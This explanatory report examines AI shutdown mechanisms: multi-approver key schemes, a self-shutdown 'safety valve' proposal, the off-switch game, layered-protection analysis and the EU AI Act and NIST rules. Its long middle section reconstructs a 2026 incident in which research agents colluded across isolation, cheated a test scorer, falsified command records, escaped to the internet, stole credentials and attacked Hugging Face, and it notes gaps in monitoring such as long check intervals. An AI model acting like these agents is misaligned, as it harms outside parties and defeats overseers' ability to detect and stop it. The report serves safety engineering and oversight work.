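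To guard against misuse by an insider, the mechanism should require a second approver and record every use in a log the insider cannot edit. Checking the signature does not help, because the insider's key is genuine.

A single channel may also control more than its designers realise. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a July 2025 incident in which engineers deployed a faulty code change to a control cluster that mainly handled low-priority work but also ran some live services. Errors in ChatGPT's search function rose for about 35 minutes, and one model's API was degraded for about 20 minutes. This was an accident, but an attacker with access to that cluster could have disrupted the same services. Operators should trace which services each channel can stop and limit each key to the services it needs. If one key must be able to stop everything, using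 it should require stricter approval.

### One key-holder or two of three

Requiring more than one person to approve a shutdown makes a false shutdown less likely, but it can also delay a real one. Suppose, for illustration, that over a year an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any one key-holder, and that each key-holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable in an emergency. Suppose also, at first, that key-holders fail independently of one another.

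With one key-holder, the chance of wrongful activation is 1% and the chance of failure to act is 5%. If any two of three key-holders must approve, an attacker has to compromise at least two. The chance of this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* is the chance of compromising one. The first term is the chance of compromising exactly two, and the second is the chance of compromising all three. For *p* = 0.01, the total is about 0.03%. The same formula gives the chance that too few key-holders are available if *p* is the chance that one is unavailable. For *p* = 0.05, this is about 0.7%.

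| Approval needed | Wrongful activation | Failure to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One key-holder | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Of the three-person rules, only two-of-three improves on the single key-holder in both columns. The improvement shrinks quickly if the key-holders share a weakness. Suppose a tenth of each person's risk comes from a common cause, such as a login service that all three use. Extra approvals don't reduce that part of the risk, because one event can defeat all three people. Wrongful activation rises to about 0.12%, four times the earlier figure, and failure to act to about 1.1%. If half of the risk of compromise is shared, wrongful activation is about 0.5%, still half the figure for a single key-holder. Giving the three people different login services, devices and phone networks may therefore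 reduce risk more than adding a fourth person.

Delay matters as much, since an agent that takes one action a second will complete 300 actions in five minutes. The 5% figure assumes there is enough time to reach people. If key-holders must decide within five minutes, perhaps 30% would not answer in time. A single key-holder would then fail 30% of the time and a two-of-three rule about 22%. If a one-minute deadline raises the non-response rate to 60%, the two-of-three rule fails about 65% of the time, which is worse than relying on one person. The two rules are equally reliable when the non-response rate is 50%.

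One compromise lets any key-holder pause a system for half an hour but requires a second approval for a longer shutdown. The designers must then decide what happens if no second person answers. Lifting the pause automatically could restart a dangerous system, but extending it would let one stolen key cause a long outage. Restarting should need two approvals in any case, because an attacker who wants the system running would try to get it restarted.

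### The shutdown safety valve

All these designs rely on a person or a monitor to notice a problem. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines an alternative in which a sufficiently capable AI would shut itself down. It starts from the familiar worry that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The proposal, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, is to make shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. A system too weak to shut itself down would do the useful work, while one strong enough to be dangerous would, in theory, shut itself down first.

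The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, reliable shutdown button just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. Designers would ensure that every worrying ability gives the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For instance, if they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. For manipulation, they can open the inner sandbox when the AI solves puzzles about other people's thinking that are easier than manipulating a real person.

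Conitzer gives an informal proof that this would work under four assumptions. The paper treats an AI's capabilities as a list of scores, but one score is enough to show the logic. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and can leave the inner sandbox at 40.

- The way out must open below the danger level for every dangerous capability, so designers have to foresee all of them.
- Developers must test a system between 40 and 60, and finish evaluating it, before they try anything stronger. A jump from 35 to 65 would skip the warning.
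- The system they test must leave the inner sandbox and press the button immediately.
- Developers must then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a system that scores 60. Conitzer calls them "rather strong" and says the exercise mainly shows how hard it is to make the arrangement foolproof. Training might produce an AI that only appears to have the intended goal. An AI with a general instruction to complete every task might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, perhaps making major changes in the world to do so. It might also seek shutdown in a disastrous way, or first create other AIs to make sure the shutdown had worked.

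Conitzer also doubts that people would respect the result. A company whose AI had shut itself down might keep strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again until the AI could do serious harm before it could reach the button. If the valve worked for years, society might come to depend on the AI, which could then find a way to switch itself off. Conitzer therefore suggests puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

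The paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that a real model would behave as the proof requires. The valve also would not replace an ordinary switch, because an agent that can't leave the inner sandbox may still be able to delete a company's files, and a person would have to stop it. Conitzer presents the idea as one tool among others.

### What an independent test would have to show

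CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has ended jobs or how many false alerts led to a stop. The 35-second limit is therefore the company's own claim. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, California Governor Newsom's September order says that independent checks of shutdown mechanisms should be continuous.

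A tester should measure the time from the shutdown order to the last output on any machine, and report the slowest result as well as the average. An idle system is the easiest to stop, so the test should start at partial load, perhaps a tenth of normal traffic, and increase in steps towards full load. Partial load also shows whether the switch can stop one job without disturbing the others, and whether software that moves work between machines restarts the stopped job elsewhere. A small trial is not enough by itself. Before its December 2024 outage, OpenAI had tested its new monitoring software on a cluster too small to reveal the overload.

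Dependent services should stay connected during the test, with dummy accounts in place of real money and customers. If the tester disconnects them, the test can show that the model stopped responding, but not what happened to a payment in progress or whether the fallback took over. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents told to stop have lost their access and have stopped acting. The drill has to include agents working together, because testing one agent at a time could not detect whether agents interfere with each other's shutdown. Financial Express describes a study of 17 models in which agents did this far more often in multi-agent runs than in control runs, though the experiments took place in controlled settings and do not show that deployed systems would do the same.

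The tester should also attack the switch. Song and colleagues say that checking whether emergency mechanisms can withstand human error and exploitation by capable AI is a significant unsolved challenge. In a basic trial, the tester would cut the network, crash the controller, send expired and repeated orders, and try to act with one key where the rules require two. The tester would then check that the weights and logs had survived and that the operator could restart the service in stages.

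A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. After ten successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting the 0.7% figure for two-of-three approval would take about 410 consecutive successes under conditions resembling a real emergency. Few operators would stop a live service that often, but they could run most of the trials on single jobs and hold a few full drills on dates that the key-holders do not know in advance.

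## What must hold for a shutdown to prevent harm

A common reply to warnings about dangerous AI is that if a system misbehaves, someone can switch it off. A reliable switch is only part of what this argument needs. It rests on six premises:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. They trace it to the right system.
3. They can reach every relevant copy of that system.
4. Someone decides to stop it in time.
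5. Stopping the system ends the harm.
6. Stopping it does not cause a greater harm.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give three main reasons why a simple off switch may not be sufficient: distributed systems, human dependence and the problem of detection. They treat control as a property of a whole system. They generally break a path to catastrophe into steps and look for separate evidence for each, because support for one step does not establish the rest. The same method suits the case for shutdown, since proof that a switch works does not support the other premises. Likewise, a failed shutdown does not prove that catastrophe would follow, because a shutdown that comes too late may lead to a serious but recoverable incident. Most of the evidence so far comes from one such incident.

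### The attack on Hugging Face, day by day

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

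The timeline combines METR's findings with OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | What stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity, which staff trace to ExploitGym | Nothing |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server | OpenAI takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
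| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | Nothing |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt environment | Nothing |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's servers | Nothing |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command on those servers | Nothing |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons | Most of the attack's coordinators |
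| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Nothing further |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Nothing yet |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders act on the alert | The first ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running at all |
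| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report the research model's family shut down | All known work using those models |
| 25 July | OpenAI widens the shutdown | Training and inference for the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI identifies another version from the same family | That version |

The evidence is better for the attack than for the response. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It starts two days before the first theft of internal data, probably because it includes the agents' preparations. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, but they relied heavily on AI agents to read them and warned that those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR did not examine how OpenAI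 responded, so the dates of its shutdowns come from OpenAI's own account.

### Noticing the danger and finding its source

Operators can reasonably be expected to notice a misbehaving agent, because every step passes through machines they control and many models write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI found that its agents were highly explicit in that reasoning when they tried to deceive the test's automated scorer. This somewhat supports the company's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI made that estimate after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for.

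People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem at the time without recognising it. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Even after OpenAI discovered the server takeover on 5 July, the leaders of incident response did not understand the significance of the messages. The response finally began with an alert about an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and no alarm at OpenAI led anyone to the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

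Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent made the record show one command while a different one ran. The examples were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people, but a human reviewer who relied only on the recorded commands could also have been misled.

Once someone notices harm, they have to find the system responsible. This is easiest when the operator has given every job its own identification number. Two organisations can also compare evidence to find the system. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials it had found among its agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies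 were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but at first could not name the attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events, yet the company did not know whether the agents used a hosted model or an open-weight one. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An official with the power to order a shutdown that day would not have known which company to send the order to. If the agents had been running on an open-weight model, there might have been no company to send it to.

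### Reaching every copy

OpenAI was about as well placed as it could be to find every copy of the research model. The model was unreleased, only a few staff used it, and the company controlled the machines. An operator in that position can search its own storage, lock the weights and refuse to run them.

Even so, the search took several days. OpenAI's staff reported that all work involving the model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July the company identified another checkpoint (a saved version of a model). It had received little traffic, which may be why the first search missed it. There is no indication that it did harm in the interval. A search across several cloud companies would probably take longer, and if a model's weights had been published, the developer could not reach some copies at all.

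Finding every copy of one model may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on a server, and used them to regain administrator access. A shutdown confined to the earlier agents' model would have left the new agents running. To prevent them from regaining access, responders would have had to stop the whole evaluation or remove what the earlier agents had left.

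### Deciding in time

An internal test should be one of the easiest things to stop, because a false alarm only wastes computing time and delays a result. A company can make the decision even easier by stopping work automatically when nobody responds to an alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts partly does this.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had enough information to stop a run. They had traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required. They may have expected strange network activity from a test of hacking ability. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause or end an activity and who must approve restarting it, which suggests responsibility was unclear.

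The decision to restart can matter as much as the decision to stop. OpenAI took the affected server offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber evaluations two days later, before it understood how the agents were working together. The agents soon found another way to communicate and to reach the internet.

### Ending the harm without causing more

Stopping inference prevents an agent from planning further steps. The unexplained stop on 12 July gives a rough idea of how much this helps. The eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day, and METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, although this was partly because the attack had not produced the information the agents wanted.

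The attack continued anyway. The agents still running collected more credentials on 12 July and downloaded four private code repositories shortly after midnight on 13 July. They could still read what the disabled agents had posted on the message board. Disabling most of a group of agents may therefore achieve less than the number disabled suggests, if the remaining agents can use the same stolen credentials.

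A complete stop would also have left damage behind. Stopping a model does not retrieve data it has copied or cancel a password it has stolen. Some agents had set up automatic triggers to send information to the message board after their runs ended. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

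Stopping the ExploitGym test put almost nobody at risk, whereas suspending GPT-5.6 Sol everywhere would have put customers who relied on it at risk. The agents in the test used that model without its usual safeguards, and in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the company's production set-up could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It therefore made sense to stop the test and leave the public service running. Even this narrower shutdown hindered investigators, because METR could not question the research model after OpenAI had deactivated it.

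Stopping an AI system is much more dangerous when an essential service depends on it and nothing can replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate decisions to AI may still keep effective decision rights and the option of replacing it. If a hospital has lost that option, its managers may be right not to use even a working switch immediately.

### The time condition

All the steps have to fit into the time before the harm occurs:

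*t*(detection) + *t*(attribution) + *t*(decision) + *t*(execution) < *t*(harm)

The time to harm, *t*(harm), runs from the start of the dangerous behaviour to the damage that the shutdown is supposed to prevent. If an agent will delete a database in ten minutes, a switch that takes 35 seconds is fast enough only if people take less than about nine and a half minutes to do everything else.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related problem, the gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, as they acknowledge, whereas hours are easier to measure, at least after an incident.

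Response time in the Hugging Face attack can be measured from 00:06 on 8 July, when agents reached the internet from the rebuilt environment. They first obtained internal data from Hugging Face about 77 hours later. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 276 hours after the start, and the first runs stopped 5.6 hours after the alert. That last interval covered tracing the alert to ExploitGym, deciding what to do and beginning the shutdown.

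Detection therefore took about 98% of the total. A faster switch would not have changed the outcome, because even if OpenAI had stopped every agent the moment the alert sounded, it would have missed the deadline by about 199 hours. When the alert sounded, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for nearly six days.

A prompt shutdown could have limited the damage at OpenAI. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 keys and other secrets from one of the company's stores. They later gained full control of an underlying machine. A shutdown within half an hour of the alert would probably have prevented both, if it had covered the right runs.

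Earlier detection would have made speed less important. If monitoring had given OpenAI 24 hours' warning of the breach, a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have finished with about 18 hours to spare. This assumes staff would have acted on the warning, and on 27 June they did not act on the one they had. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to stop the run staff were looking at that day and also delay later runs until it understood the problem, because the runs behind the attack began on 7 July.

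A better switch could still help, because staff may be more willing to pause one evaluation if they can do so without disturbing other work and can easily resume it. In August, OpenAI was developing tools to stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task. If the on-call staff had had these tools in June, they might have paused the run while they investigated, although nobody can know.

The damage to Hugging Face accumulated over several days, whereas the inequality treats harm as a single event. A stop just before 16:07 on 11 July would have been too late to prevent the first theft of credentials, but it would have prevented agents from running commands on the servers. A stop late on 12 July would have kept the four code repositories private. The 17,600 recorded actions average about 160 an hour, so a half-hour delay allowed about 80 more on average. The actual number varied because most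 of the activity fell on a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face could not stop the model, and by the time it locked the agents out, much of the damage had happened. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

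### The off-switch game

The six premises do not cover whether the AI system will let people use the switch. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, examines when a system would have a reason to leave the shutdown decision to a person.

In the game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to a human, *U*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off. Switching off has a value of zero.

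Suppose the human knows *U* and always chooses correctly. The human allows the action when *U* is positive and prevents it when *U* is negative, so waiting yields the larger of *U* and zero, written max(*U*, 0). The robot compares the expected values, which are averages weighted by probability:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is higher. The inequality holds because max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least zero, so its average is at least the average of *U* and at least zero. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

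For example, let *U* be +10 with a probability of 60% and −20 with a probability of 40%. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6. The robot gains by letting the human control the switch because the human has information that the robot lacks.

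Human error reduces this gain. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the value of waiting becomes 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 4.6. Above about 43%, the robot does better switching itself off, which is at least safe.

The result is less reassuring when the robot is more confident. In the table, the two possible values of *U* stay the same, and only how strongly the robot believes the action is good changes.

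| Belief that the action is good | Best value without waiting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which waiting is worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0, by switching off | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7, by acting | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7, by acting | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10, by acting | 10 | 0% |

At 90% confidence, a robot that expects people to be wrong a quarter of the time has a reason to act without asking. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect human, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. This is true even if the robot's certainty is mistaken. At 90% confidence, waiting for a perfect human adds only 2 to the expected value, so a delay that reduces that value by more than 2 also removes the reason to wait.

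The argument also assumes that the robot is trying to maximise value to the human. If it has some other goal, learning that the human objects gives it no reason to stop. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents cheat. More uncertainty about human wishes would not have helped much, because the agents already knew enough to see that they should not take part.

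## Shutdown as one layer of a security programme

Safety engineers distinguish primary controls from last-resort controls. A primary control, such as a guard over a blade, works during normal operation to keep a hazard from arising or reaching anyone. A last-resort control limits the damage once the primary controls have failed. An AI kill switch is normally a last-resort control, because by the time anyone uses it, the system is already doing something it should not.

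The same equipment can serve as both a primary control and a last resort. According to Raj, OpenAI requires every research job that runs agents to have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe. Withholding approval is a primary control because it keeps a dangerous job from starting, while ending the job through Control Room after an alert is a last resort.

### What each layer hands to the next

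Shutdown belongs to the fourth of five layers in a typical security programme. Each layer after the first depends on information or time that an earlier one provides.

| Layer | Its task | What it hands on | Usual owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention | Make dangerous behaviour rare through training, testing and narrow permissions | A record of what the agent may do and how it has misbehaved in tests | The model's developer; the customer for permissions |
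| Containment | Limit what a misbehaving agent can reach | Logs of blocked attempts, and time to act | The security or infrastructure team |
| Monitoring | Notice misbehaviour and trace it to a job | An alert with the job's identity and the evidence | The monitoring team |
| Response | Decide what to do, then restrict or stop the system | A system in a safe state, with weights and logs intact | An incident lead with authority to stop it |
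| Recovery | Repair the damage and restore service | Findings that change training, limits and alerts | The service's owner, with the investigators |

For the wholesaler's invoice agent, prevention means training the model not to copy customer records and giving the agent only the access it needs to handle invoices. Containment is a network rule that blocks connections to unknown servers abroad. If the agent keeps trying to get past the rule, the monitoring team can notice the blocked attempts before any records have left.

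OpenAI's monitoring layer has three stages, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Simple detectors first screen the model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the whole sequence of events. The most advanced training runs skip the detectors, and the reviewing model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. An agent that works for three hours in one turn might therefore finish before the reviewing model checks it. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

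OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts. The teams must then apply the company's 30-minute rule. Paging three teams makes it more likely that someone answers, but each may expect another to decide. One named person on duty should have the authority to stop the job without waiting for the others.

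Recovery from a shutdown should include work to prevent the same failure from happening again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. If it had only stopped and restarted the model, the same failures would probably have returned.

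Someone also has to judge whether the layers are enough together, because each team mainly sees its own layer. At OpenAI, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

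### Layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. They start with an initiating event, such as the failure of a cooling pump, and estimate how often it happens. They then multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

*f*(accident) = *f*(event) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

A safeguard gets its own *p* only if it can prevent the accident by itself, whatever caused the event and whether or not the other layers have failed. Engineers must also be able to test it.

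Suppose that a company's agents begin a dangerous action 10 times a year, and that containment, monitoring and shutdown each fail one time in ten. Treating all three as independent layers gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century.

This is far too optimistic, because monitoring and shutdown are not separate layers. People use the switch only after something alerts them, and the alert prevents an accident only if someone then stops the agent. Both have to work, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so together they form one layer that fails 19% of the time. That gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.19 accidents a year, or about one every five years. Without containment, there would be 1.9 a year.

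Even 0.19 may be too low, because the single figure for monitoring can cover several steps. In OpenAI's advanced training runs, the reviewing model has to flag the problem, the investigating agent has to confirm it, and a person has to take it seriously. If each of these three steps and the switch itself fails one time in ten, the response works only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, and the accident rate rises to 0.34 a year. Extra stages reduce false alarms and save computing power, but each gives a person or model another chance to dismiss a real attack. OpenAI's rule that staff pause by default helps with the human step.

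Containment and monitoring may also fail together. An agent skilled enough to escape an isolated environment is probably better than average at hiding what it does next. If the response fails in 50% of those cases instead of 19%, there will be 0.5 accidents a year. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki say that analysts have to look for shared vulnerabilities before making claims about overall risk.

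Analysts can also count a safeguard twice without noticing. Song and colleagues divide safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them afterwards, but acknowledge that the categories overlap. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can fall into different categories depending on what counts as the system, but a layer-of-protection analysis should include it only once.

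The method suits a chemical plant better than a persistent agent, because an agent can keep trying after a safeguard stops it. If each attempt to escape has an independent 10% chance of success, an agent that makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of escaping at least once. Analysts should therefore count attempts, or treat a whole campaign as one event and assume a much higher chance that containment fails. The Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, was such a campaign.

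There is little data for any of these probabilities. OpenAI's estimate of how early its new monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack comes from a single replay of the recorded activity. In that replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

A better source of data is OpenAI's further review of a random 5% of the activity that passes its first detectors. If reviewers found two dangerous cases in that sample, there would probably be about 40 in all the activity that had passed. This method estimates how many cases the detectors miss, although the reviewers may miss some too.

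### Where to invest

The example can also show which improvement prevents the most accidents. Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest as before.

| Change | Accidents a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.19 |
| Halve the switch's failure rate | 0.145 |
| Halve monitoring's failure rate | 0.145 |
| Make the switch perfect | 0.10 |
| Halve containment's failure rate | 0.095 |
| Halve the number of dangerous events | 0.095 |

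Halving containment failures prevents slightly more accidents than making the switch perfect. Even a perfect switch leaves 0.1 accidents a year, because monitoring misses one dangerous event in ten. A company that already has a fairly good switch should usually spend its next dollar on prevention, containment or detection, unless improving the switch is much cheaper.

If a company's monitoring catches 90% of events but its switch fails half the time, it has 0.55 accidents a year. Reducing the switch's failure rate to one in ten cuts this to 0.19. The benefit depends on how good the monitoring is. If monitoring caught only 30% of events, the same improvement to the switch would reduce accidents from 0.85 to 0.73 a year.

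ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The result suggests that many organisations have a poor kill switch or none, although Kiteworks sells security software and an untested switch may still work.

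The right investment also changes as a model moves into service. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident of the model's behaviour. OpenAI explains that employees who later use the model can give it access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, and that the company then relies more on alignment (training a model to behave as intended), system-level protections and real-time monitoring. In the example, if wider access made containment fail half the time, accidents would rise to 0.95 a year. Alignment alone would have to cut dangerous events from ten a year to two to bring accidents back to 0.19.

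### What industrial standards require

Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, designers first remove hazards through design, then add guards and other protective measures, and finally warn users about the remaining risk. ISO 13850, which covers emergency stops, classifies the stop as a complementary protective measure and does not allow it to replace guards or other safety functions. The stop must take priority over the machine's other functions, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

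Automatic shutdown has a higher status. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. In such a plant, a sensor might measure the pressure, a controller compare the reading with a limit, and a valve close automatically if the pressure is too high. Under IEC 61511, this can count as a full protective layer, but engineers have to rate the whole chain from sensor to valve. The AI example combines monitoring and shutdown for the same reason.

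The lowest rating, safety integrity level 1, allows a function that operates no more than once a year to fail less than 10% of the time on average. The response layer in the example fails 19% of the time, so it would not qualify. If monitoring and the switch were equally reliable, each could fail no more than about 5% of the time for the layer to qualify.

An AI kill switch that a person presses after reading an alert resembles an emergency stop. A monitor that can end a job by itself is more like the automatic valve. A developer could reasonably rely more on the monitor if the developer had evidence of how often it fails.

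IEC 61511 also requires designers to assess whether one cause could defeat several layers. They can credit a safeguard that runs in the plant's ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, because that system is not built to the same standard. AI safeguards could also fail from a shared cause. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the reviewing model and the agent come from the same family, a flaw in their common training could cause the agent to misbehave and keep the reviewer from detecting it.

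Engineers cannot apply these standards to AI unchanged. They know roughly how often a type of valve fails because many identical valves have been in service for years, but a new AI model may behave differently from its predecessor. The requirement to rate the whole chain transfers more easily than the numerical targets.

### Stop functions in the EU AI Act and NIST's framework

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the clearest existing legal requirement for a stop function. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but not frontier models as such. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate and proportionate, use a "stop" button or a similar procedure to halt them in a safe state.

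Using the stop button is the last of five abilities that the article requires of overseers. They must also be able to understand the system's limits and watch for problems, remain aware of the human tendency to trust automated advice, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people, and to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. A bank that had a stop button but nobody trained to recognise a faulty credit decision would not comply.

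None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

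The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and that people know who is responsible for using those mechanisms. It also covers monitoring after deployment, incident response, recovery and safe decommissioning. It sets no time limit for a shutdown and no acceptable failure rate, so two organisations could both claim to follow it with switches of very different quality.

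### Safety cases before frontier training

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats them as a way to justify deploying a system in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed also writing them before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task and the developer's software rewards the better results.

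The guidelines start with prevention. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists checks of the training data and penalties for models that exploit flaws in a test. Developers should also track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Software that grades the model's answers should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions from the monitor.

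To test containment, developers should use versions of the model in training to attack their own isolated environments and every service the model could reach. Monitoring should favour catching real problems over avoiding false alarms, and developers should keep the transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. Shutdown is the last layer, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time.

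Under OpenAI's proposal, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The people in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents, including in their performance reviews. To recover from an incident, developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models. Otherwise they might shut the model down but keep training its successor on the faulty output.

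The managers with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give the board and technical staff a veto too, so that it isn't concentrated at one level of management. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. This would also improve the data, because blocked attempts are much more common than accidents and show how often the outer layers are tested.

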